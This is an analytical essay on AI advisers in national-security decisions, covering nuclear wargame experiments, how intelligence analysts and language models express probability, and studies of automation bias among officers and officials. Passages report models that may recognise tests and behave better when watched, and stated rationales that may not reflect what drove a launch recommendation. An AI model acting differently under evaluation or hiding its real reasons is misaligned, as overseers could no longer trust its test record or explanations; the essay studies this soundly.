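In Payne's games, the model played a leader, so it had to act, and its goal was to win. An adviser can instead set out several options, acknowledge uncertainty and leave the choice to someone with different goals. This difference matters because governments mostly want advice from AI. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and that nuclear operations are a lower priority.

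Touchent's experiment partly answers the objection, because its models were explicitly advisers. GPT-5.2 still recommended a launch in 93–100% of runs, including those in which Alpha was already winning. But the prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory with no downside. An adviser who takes such instructions literally will recommend a launch, so GPT-5.2 may have been acting out of obedience as much as aggression.

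These experiments therefore do not show how far a current model's advice would lean towards force in a real crisis. To find out, researchers would need to give models and experienced human advisers the same realistic cases, in which both striking and waiting had serious downsides, and compare their advice. The experiments do show that recommendations about nuclear weapons can change with details that should be irrelevant. Rivera and colleagues also warn that a leader who carries out a model's proposals with little thought has effectively put the model in charge.

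### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Reading a model's reasons may not reveal a slant, because those reasons may not have determined its advice. Payne's models had to write their assessment before choosing an action, which rules out the simplest kind of excuse invented afterwards, but Payne found mixed evidence on whether the assessments determined the choices. Claude's stated limit on escalation matched its behaviour. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its worsening position and did little about it. Claude once wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn.

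In Touchent's English runs with Alpha already winning, Claude Sonnet recommended a launch in 1 of the 13 answers that used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 that did not, so its stated reasons were clearly related to its choices. Yet the experiment shows that the language of the analysis could change the recommendation, and none of the rationales Touchent quotes mentions language. One English answer justified a launch by saying it removed all remaining risk. A leader who read this would naturally think that the decision depended on risk. The stated reasons may have helped produce the answer without explaining why the model relied on them and not on others.

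A persuasive explanation is weak evidence that a model's advice is right, because models can write one for almost any conclusion. Suppose a model gives a persuasive explanation for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A leader who thinks an answer is 50% likely to be right should raise that to only about 51% after reading a persuasive explanation for it. The facts cited in the explanation are more useful, because staff can check at least some of them.

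### Tests that a model recognises

Nearly all this evidence comes from tests, and as Kaur noted, a model may behave differently when it detects one. OpenAI's November 2026 system card (safety report) for GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves worse elsewhere, but it makes a clean record less informative. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests but recognises 900 of them and behaves better in those than it normally would, only the other 100 provide evidence about ordinary use. By the rule of three, the highest plausible failure rate is then about 3%, ten times the 0.3% implied by counting all 1,000.

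A test can make a model seem more or less cautious than it would be in real use. When Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, but all nine would choose a move once the prompt described an academic game. Testers might conclude from the direct question alone that these models would never recommend a launch, or from the game alone that they recommend it readily, without knowing what the models would tell a real president.

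This problem is smaller for forecasts made during ordinary work, because a routine question about next week's naval exercise looks the same to the model whether or not anyone plans to score the answer.

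## Telling a leader how likely something is

Someone has to put an analyst's or AI system's estimate into words or numbers. Even a sound estimate can mislead a leader who interprets the words differently from the person who wrote them.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote in a National Intelligence Estimate that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that approved the wording, what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds (Kent, *Words of Estimative Probability*, 1964).

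Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, so they had agreed on the same sentence with different probabilities in mind. No attack took place.

With a colleague, Max Foster, Kent drew up a table that tied a few phrases to percentages.

| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
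| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate. He wanted writers to stop adding adjectives to it, because phrases such as "distinct possibility" hint at odds without committing the writer to any. He also wanted readers to notice that if analysts wrote that Fidel Castro would almost certainly not try to shoot down an American spy plane, there was still a chance of up to about 5% that he would.

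Some colleagues liked the table, but others laughed at it or ignored it. Kent called his most serious opponents "poets". They thought he was giving language a bogus precision, and that a writer on such uncertain matters could convey only a general impression. Kent admitted they had one good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer expresses it. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and spent years nagging his associates instead.

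A similar misunderstanding may have affected the Bay of Pigs invasion. Early in 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and gave it a "fair chance" of success. According to Peter Wyden's history *Bay of Pigs* (1979), General David Gray, who led the review, meant about 30%. The planners later moved the landing site, and the invasion collapsed within three days. A president who took "fair" to mean better than even would not have known that his own officers thought the plan would probably fail.

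### The estimates of bin Laden's whereabouts

Fifty years later, President Barack Obama's advisers gave him numbers, but he still found their advice confusing. In March 2011 they met to discuss whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) draws on several published accounts of the debate. The leader of the CIA team put the chance as high as 95%, while Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60%. Most people said about 80%, but a few said 40% or even 30%. Obama reportedly complained that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion", and decided that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

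Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a leader can always reduce such a range to one number. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble. One urn has 40% red marbles and the other 80%, but you can't tell them apart. Your chance of winning is:

½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%

If a leader finds estimates of 40% and 80% equally believable, the combined estimate is their average, 60%. Acting as if the chance were 50% would give the lower estimate more weight, which contradicts the leader's view that the two are equally believable. If the higher estimate seems twice as believable, the combined estimate is 67%.

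Four of the figures Obama heard (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) average 69%. His estimate of fifty-fifty gave the low figures extra weight, although the lowest came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that caution lowered his estimate. Caution should affect the decision, not the probability. A president who fears a failed raid can demand a higher probability before ordering one, but that fear is no reason to believe that bin Laden is less likely to be there.

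Averaging does throw away the disagreement, which can be informative. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example in which two analysts both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns that it is secretly importing weapons and moves to 30%. The other learns of large, unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but an analyst who knew both facts should give a higher figure than either. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

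odds = (30/70) × (40/60) ÷ (5/95) ≈ 5.4 to 1, or about 84%

The true figure is probably lower, because a country importing weapons is also more likely to hold exercises. Even so, the average leaves out most of the danger. An agency will make the same mistake if it gives different documents to several AI systems and averages their answers. It should pool the evidence before anyone makes an estimate. This was less of a problem with the Abbottabad estimates because, according to Morell, everyone was looking at the same intelligence.

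Disagreement among analysts can also show what to investigate. The trail to the compound began with a man thought to have been bin Laden's courier, who had said on the phone that he was "with the same people as before". Suppose the chance that bin Laden is there is 80% if the man meant al-Qaeda and 40% if he did not. A president who must decide tonight can use 60%, but one who can wait a week should know that finding out whom he meant would move the estimate by 20 points. The case for a single number survives the objection, but the number needs a sentence or two beside it explaining why the analysts differ.

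### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and analytic confidence is how solid the basis for that probability is. US agencies usually rate confidence as low, medium or high, depending on the quality of the information. Officials often confuse likelihood with confidence. For example, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called the Abbottabad probability estimates percentages "of confidence".

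Friedman and Zeckhauser think that a label such as "medium confidence" does little to help a leader choose. They want analysts to say how far an estimate could move, and how soon. In each of their three hypothetical cases, the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70% today.

| What analysts expect | The estimate in a month |
|---|---|
| They have exhausted their sources | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely |
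| Some useful reporting | 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (20%) or 0% (5%) |
| Possibly decisive evidence | Still 70% (a 50% chance), 100% (35%) or 0% (15%) |

A leader gains little by waiting in the first case but may gain a great deal in the third. This way of stating confidence would also have helped in 2002, when US agencies had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. If analysts had been required to name what could change their minds, an interview with Curveball would have been an obvious answer.

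A weakness of the proposal is that an estimate may be unlikely to change either because the evidence is already strong or because there is hardly any evidence and no more is coming. Friedman and Zeckhauser would reply that 70% means the same thing in both cases. That is true if the estimate is well calibrated, but an estimate based on very little evidence is more likely to be badly calibrated, so the leader should know which case applies.

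Their method also provides a test of consistency. In every row of the table, the possible future estimates average 70% when weighted by their chances. They have to, because an analyst who expects new evidence to raise the estimate should raise it now. Staff can put the same test to an AI system. Suppose it estimates 70% today and gives a 30% chance that a satellite will find a convoy. It would raise its estimate to 95% if the satellite finds one and lower it to 65% if not. Weighted by their chances, those two estimates average 74%, not 70%, so at least one of the four figures is wrong.

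### The official scales

American and British intelligence bodies adopted standard vocabularies for likelihood in the mid-2000s, partly because of Iraq. The table compares the scale in a 2015 US directive with a later British yardstick.

| United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
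| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–75% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more |

The British scale has gaps, so an analyst whose estimate is 22% has to round it. It also includes the term "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. The American scale has no gaps, but its "unlikely" covers everything from a one-in-five chance to nearly an even chance.

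Both scales work worst for small probabilities, the range where disasters fall. In the earlier missile-fuelling example, a warning raised the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 4.3%. The American scale still calls 4.3% "almost no chance", which would reassure a leader even though the danger had risen 43-fold. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the same complaint about "remote", which could mean one in ten or one in a million.

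Analysts also don't use the words as the scales prescribe. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, criticises the American scale and an earlier version of the British one because neither was based on evidence of how people use the phrases. In one study she reviews, 119 CIA analysts were asked to list the phrases they used, and they produced 170. In another, 61 Canadian and British analysts put the official phrases in roughly the right order but gave them different numbers from the official ones. They also did not distinguish numerically between "very likely" and "almost certain". On the American scale, a "very likely" event can have a 20% chance of not happening, compared with at most 5% for an "almost certain" one.

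For most of this history, analysts rarely expressed uncertainty in numbers. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994. According to Dhami's summary, only 4% gave numerical odds or percentages, and 18% gave no indication of how uncertain their forecasts were.

### Experiments on officers and officials

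Many practitioners feared that giving leaders numerical probabilities would make them too bold. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials at two US military colleges and 3,017 members of the public. Most of the officials were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence and other agencies.

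In the first experiment, participants read about proposed actions such as a hostage rescue in Syria. Half saw the chances in words and half saw them in numbers, with "65 percent" replacing "likely". They then used a seven-point scale to rate their support for the action and for waiting for more information.

Numbers made people more cautious than words did, and no group became clearly bolder. Among 199 officials who judged only the hostage rescue, average support for it fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Support also fell among the public. Among the other 208 officials, who judged three different missions, support fell by only 0.10, which could easily be chance.

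Part of this caution may come from how the researchers translated the words into numbers. In one version of the hostage case, the risk of harming civilians was "unlikely" in words and 35% in numbers. But people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, according to norms that Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper. The officials who saw numbers may have been judging a mission that looked more dangerous. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of numbers themselves, but it is strong evidence against using words, because officials who read "unlikely" approved a mission that was riskier than they realised.

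In the second experiment, 208 of the officials and 1,561 members of the public made their own estimates on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Answering in numbers made officials less accurate in this experiment. Those who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, although other ways of converting the phrases reduced the gap to 6–8%. People using numbers also gave extreme estimates more often. Officials' numerical estimates were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for officials using words.

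The weakest estimators caused most of the damage. Among the better half, words and numbers showed no statistically significant difference. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct the problem, and cite evidence that even an hour of it markedly reduces overconfidence. Together, the two experiments support giving leaders numbers, provided the people who produce them have had some practice.

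### False precision, anchoring and blame

The most common objection to numbers is that they look more scientific than the judgement behind them. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone percentages in its products. But an analyst can round to "about 70%" with very little loss of accuracy. Misstating a probability adds, on average, the square of the error to the Brier score, so rounding to the nearest 5% adds at most about 0.0006. If an analyst means 20% by "unlikely" and the reader assumes 32.5%, the middle of the American range, the misunderstanding adds about 0.016, or 25 times as much.

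A leader who hears "70%" first may also adjust too little when new evidence arrives, which psychologists call anchoring. In the 2017 experiments, people who saw numbers were more eager to gather information, which is somewhat reassuring, but the experiments did not test whether those people then changed their minds enough. Words can anchor people too. The phrase "high confidence" probably made it harder to doubt that Iraq had the weapons, and no one could tell how much doubt the phrase left. Whether an estimate is given in numbers or words, saying in advance which evidence would change it is a reasonable precaution.

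Fear of blame is the objection to using numbers that depends most on leaders themselves. Canadian analysts told a researcher they worried that managers would use numbers to evaluate them, because numbers are easy to test. Vague words are safer for analysts, who can reinterpret them afterwards. But a leader who wants to know whether advice deserves trust needs a record that someone can score.

Scoring has to reward honest estimates, however. Friedman and Zeckhauser criticise the popular idea of an analyst's "batting average". Suppose an analyst in 2012 thought that Syria's Bashar al-Assad had a 60% chance of staying in power. If her managers count correct predictions, she can expect 0.6 points for predicting that he will stay. If they give her as many points as the probability she put on the actual outcome, she gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average for an honest 60%. Either way,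 she does best by claiming certainty that he will stay. The Brier score removes this incentive. An AI system has no career to protect, but vague wording protects the reputation of the company selling it.

### How AI systems use probability words

Language models learn probability words from people, so they use them in many of the same ways. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into numbers and compared the answers with norms from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do but tended to give them higher numbers, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance". The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. So a leader who reads "an attack is unlikely" in a chatbot's answer will tend to imagine a smaller risk than the model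 attaches to the word.

Converting a number to a word and back introduces further errors. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word represented. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average. GPT-5.4 nano, a small, cheap model, was off by 26.8 points, which is worse than always answering 50. An office might well use one AI system to draft an assessment and a cheaper one to summarise it for the minister. If the draft gives the likelihood only in words, the summary could change the estimate without anyone noticing, much as human editors made the wording on Iraq firmer.

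A model's own opinion can also affect how it reads someone else's words. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work in which models interpreted the same phrase as a higher probability when they believed the statement it described. This bias was much larger in models than in people. An AI that favours the majority view may therefore understate an analyst's dissent when summarising it.

The probability a model says a word conveys may also differ from how often the model is right when it uses that word. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models attach an expression of uncertainty to each answer, then calculated which probability for each phrase best fitted the record of right and wrong answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, now an old model, on science questions.

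| Phrase | Fitted to GPT-4o's record | Human reading |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 100% | 92% |
| Confident | 84% | 90% |
| Almost certain | 68% | 92% |
| Very likely | 36% | 85% |

Some of these figures are probably unreliable. The fitted value for plain "likely" was 0%, which suggests that the model used some phrases too rarely for a good estimate. Still, going by these figures, a reader would have done better to trust "confident" than "almost certain". An agency could build a similar dictionary for its own system from questions with known answers. It would have to redo the work for each new model, since Duan and colleagues found that the values carry over only partly between models.

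### What readers make of a fluent answer

In experiments for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 Americans to read language models' answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Participants generally overestimated that chance on multiple-choice questions. Given one right and one wrong answer, they were more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, so they contained information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

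In one experiment, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A ten-page AI assessment may therefore persuade a minister more than a one-page version with the same evidence, and nothing in the experiment suggests the minister would judge it any better.

Wording helped more, as readers became less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and more confident when it began with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers judged the reliability of its answers better. Their own answers didn't improve, since most of them lacked the knowledge to correct the model. A leader could make better use of the same signal by sending the doubtful answers to expert staff. The models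 in this study are old and the participants were not officials, so the effects may well differ in size in a cabinet office.

A percentage can also mislead readers who don't know what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups with labels such as "85%". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. The label is supposed to help people decide whether to check an answer, but an official who made that last mistake would skip the check in the belief that the AI had already done it.

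In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues also found that indicators of confidence and sources had a small effect on how accurate an answer seemed, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. A leader who has to act on an unverifiable assessment won't learn in time whether it is correct, and so may decide based on a first impression.

### An AI's "73%"

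A chatbot may answer "73%" only because someone asked for a number, even though the figure looks calculated, as it might be in a weather model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a prompt that requires a whole number from 0 to 100 and allows no explanation, so a model has to give a precise figure even when its grounds are vague. The prompt also defines 70 as "moderately confident", which brings back Kent's problem, because the number then depends on how the model interprets a vague phrase. The study found that such figures reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right.

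The probability a model gives can also depend on how the question is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that equivalent prompts could shift a model's stated confidence in the same answer by enough to change decisions that depended on a threshold. Suppose a government has agreed to intercept a ship if the chance that it carries weapons is above 70%. If one aide's wording produces 73% and another's produces 66%, whether the government intercepts the ship depends on which wording was used.

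Chat models usually round their confidence figures, so an official who has seen many round ones may take an unrounded 73% as a sign of extra care. To show that events a system puts at 73% happen that often, rather than 70% of the time, staff would need the results of roughly 840 forecasts at exactly that figure. No government will have that many comparable crises, so a leader learns as much from "about 70%" as from "73%".

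## How people respond to AI advice

One minister may read an AI's estimate of "about 70%" and approve an operation without asking where the figure came from, while another may ignore the same figure because a machine produced it. The first may be showing automation bias, or too much reliance on a system, and the second algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system that is better than the alternative.

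Writers on military AI usually worry more about automation bias. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that legal and ethical scholars have repeated this worry so often, with so little evidence, that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. Experiments on soldiers and officials have found less automation bias than many people feared, but they mostly left out the conditions in which it seems most likely.

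### Following wrong advice

People can rely too much on a system by acting on its wrong advice or by failing to act because it raised no alarm. The analyst who passed on the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship made the first mistake. A leader will find a missing alarm harder to notice than a wrong one, because if a warning system overlooks real preparations for an attack, the leader gets no briefing or figure to question.

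Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, explain that people let a system's output replace their own search for evidence and credit the system with abilities its designers never intended. Some follow the output even when other evidence contradicts it. High accuracy seems to make this worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

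Suppose an officer takes ten minutes to check each AI output. If one output in ten is wrong, the officer will find an error every 100 minutes on average. If one in 1,000 is wrong, finding an error will take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, and most people will stop checking carefully long before then.

However, more automation bias does not always mean more mistakes. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and staff catch 80% of its errors, 2% of its outputs are errors that get through. If a better system is wrong 1% of the time and its bored staff catch only 10% of the errors, 0.9% get through. The better system is still safer unless its remaining errors are much more serious. They may well be, because a system that handles routine cases well will fail mostly in unusual ones, which are the ones that tend to reach leaders.

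The Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, is a standard example of automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents that killed three people. Failures in the system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe combined with human errors. Established practice also favoured the automated settings, so an operator who doubted the machine would have had to depart from usual procedure.

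An operator who follows such a practice may be following instructions. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who approved those procedures are at fault. They make a similar point about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system whose output personnel reportedly rubber-stamped. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike. If so, teaching the operators to be more sceptical would have changed little, because their commanders had already decided how much error to accept.

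### Rejecting correct advice

People tend to reject an algorithm's advice when they are confident in their own ability or have seen the algorithm fail, even if it is usually very reliable. Hughes and colleagues warn that decision-makers might also disregard one AI system because a different one recently failed in public.

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

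Stress may explain the crew's mistake better than dislike of machines. People who expect an attack can dismiss contrary evidence from any source, just as analysts in 2002 set aside satellite images that contradicted Curveball. But the case does show that rejecting an AI's advice, though cautious when the AI recommends force, can kill people when the AI reports that an aircraft is harmless.

### What people know about AI

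Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right, and varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

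Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI, compared with 25% for people with roughly average scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. On this view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

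The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because the 25% includes people who corrected a mistake as well as people whom the AI misled. More useful evidence comes from participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. Among those with the least background in AI, only about half of the changes were corrections, which is roughly what people who were right half the time would achieve by always following the AI. Among those with the most background, the share was nearly 70%. However, few people had much expertise, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

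In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with advice from the AI | 516 | 1,592 |
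| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Kept their first answer when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all the trials in the top row, including those where the AI was right. Only wrong advice could mislead people, and the AI was wrong about half the time, so the chance that a piece of wrong advice misled someone was roughly twice as high as the table suggests. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, Kahn and colleagues estimated the chance of following wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

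The number of trials implies that the figures of about 45%, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion in both groups, include people who had already given the same answer as the AI and had no reason to change it. Someone who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score about 50% on this measure. The experiment therefore shows that cadets were harder to mislead, but not how often anyone rejected advice they needed.

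West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, though Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove it. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it, and those who did may have been unusually diligent. Still, the cadets' attitudes suggest a sensible mixture of interest and doubt. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but less likely to think it more accurate than people.

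Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description had almost no effect on the public. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, because both gave advice that was right or wrong at random. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign that cadets base their confidence on evidence, but a supplier's exaggeration would probably have influenced them just as much. Officers who respond to claims about testing will have the right level of confidence only if those claims are true.

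### When more is at stake

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to a real decision than a survey in which participants identify drawings of aircraft and lose nothing if they are wrong. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. By Shereshevsky's account, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

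More detailed information removed the difference between the AI and the human officers. According to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, explanations of the AI's output also led participants to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully.

The participants were less willing to approve strikes suggested by the AI than by intelligence officers. That would be good judgement if a real targeting system made more mistakes than the officers. The result still matters because it contradicts the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. It is weaker evidence about a wartime headquarters, where the same person may review targets all day while a commander waits for results.

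Senior American officers also seem to be selective about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Lushenko varied the AI's features to estimate how each one affected trust. Officers trusted AI more when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was more precise, when humans kept some control, and when there was international oversight.

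Some of these preferences have little to do with whether the AI's advice is right. For example, international oversight may make a military system more legitimate without making its forecasts more accurate. The survey also measured only officers' reported trust, which may differ from how much they would rely on a system in practice.

People may also ignore an AI's advice. In simulations run by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI advice had no detectable effect on participants' decisions about whether to shoot. They seemed confident in what they could see for themselves. This result is more relevant to soldiers than to leaders who read assessments of a foreign government's intentions, because those leaders can't observe the situation directly.

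In January 2024, Hughes and colleagues ran one of the few studies of actual senior decision-makers. In the exercise, sixteen senior officials from across the British government considered a threat to the security of an election, using results from an imaginary but technically plausible AI system. They examined the AI's findings much more closely than they usually would other intelligence. They were willing to start an investigation because of the findings, but not to take high-stakes action based on them alone.

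This caution came partly from good judgement and partly from unfamiliarity with AI. Some officials sensibly asked how the system had performed in the past and how its developers had trained it. But one participant admitted to knowing too little about AI to decide with any confidence. Officials with technical expertise led the conversation, and others could not take part in some of it. In a real crisis, a cabinet might therefore rely on whichever minister sounds most comfortable with the technology, who may not understand the threat best.

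The officials also knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behaviour. People who know that a study is about trust in AI have a reason to look careful. The system was also imaginary, so none of the officials had long experience of it being right.

### Why the results conflict

Differences in stakes explain part of the conflict. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. An officer who rejects an AI's recommendation to strike can expect less blame than one who approves a strike that kills civilians. The wariness in the Israeli study may therefore partly reflect a reluctance to be responsible for deaths. To separate this from distrust of AI, researchers would need to test what officers do when the AI advises against a strike they want to carry out.

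People also rely on AI less when they have their own way to judge the answer. Among Horowitz and Kahn's participants, those who got every practice question right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Most leaders would score near the bottom if asked whether a missile unit is preparing to fire. They can judge whether a proposed response is politically acceptable, but they usually depend on others to tell them what is happening.

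A heavy workload can quickly make a careful reviewer careless. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 targets a year and an AI system that could produce 50 a day. One officer reviewing those 50 in a ten-hour shift would have 12 minutes for each, without a break. Staff cuts may add to the pressure. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the Maven system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. The smaller team is more efficient, but it also leaves far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

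The AI's past accuracy may be the most important factor, but it is the one on which these experiments provide the least evidence. In the aircraft task, the AI was right only about half the time and participants had not used it for long, so they had little opportunity to become complacent. A leader's staff might instead use a system that has been right for months about troop movements and diplomatic visits. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that such a record is likely to make people less vigilant, and the system may make its first serious error about a surprise attack.

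Hughes and colleagues expect decision-makers to demand less reassurance as AI becomes more common in daily life. A cautious official may therefore come to rely too much on an AI system without ever deciding to trust it more. Demanding less reassurance would be reasonable if AI systems had also become more reliable on the questions these officials face, but familiarity with a chatbot that plans holidays and summarises emails is no evidence that an AI can judge whether a rival is bluffing.

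The results also depend on whether people know they are reading AI advice. The British officials knew, and asked for more evidence. The commanders who prepared to intercept the Chinese ship apparently did not know, so any distrust of AI they had could not protect them. Labelling AI advice would help people who are too trusting, but an analyst who believes a finding, and knows that ministers discount anything from an AI, may be tempted to present it as ordinary intelligence.

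None of these experiments tested a leader under severe time pressure, surrounded by staff and advised by a system that is usually right. Staff may catch mistakes, but Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust AI because they see others using it, and that military leaders set the culture their subordinates follow. A president who praises a chatbot in front of aides may make it harder for them to report that it is wrong. A realistic experiment would have teams of experienced officials use an accurate system for several weeks before it made one serious error. It would also need cases in which the AI was right and the officials' instincts were wrong, because otherwise teams that always followed their instincts would appear to have the best judgement.

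### What helps

Putting a person in charge of an AI does not by itself produce better decisions. Lushenko cites research finding that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This can happen when people override the AI when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. A useful remedy has to help people tell when the AI is right, because raising or lowering their trust overall would replace one kind of mistake with another.

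**Deciding before seeing the AI's answer** has good experimental support. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke et al., 2026) reviews evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they must first commit to their own judgement. This can also improve the joint performance of people and AI. Both aircraft experiments used this procedure with every participant, so they probably understate how often people would follow wrong advice if they saw the AI's answer first, as people in government often will.

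People who answer before seeing the AI's advice may become attached to their first answer and ignore a good correction. A leader may also have no basis for an independent view, so it would usually make more sense for a few staff to study the evidence and write down a probability before they open the AI's assessment. If they write 30% and the AI's figure is 80%, the leader knows there is a disagreement to explain. This works only if the staff have read the underlying reports, because an AI-written summary could already have led them to the AI's conclusion.

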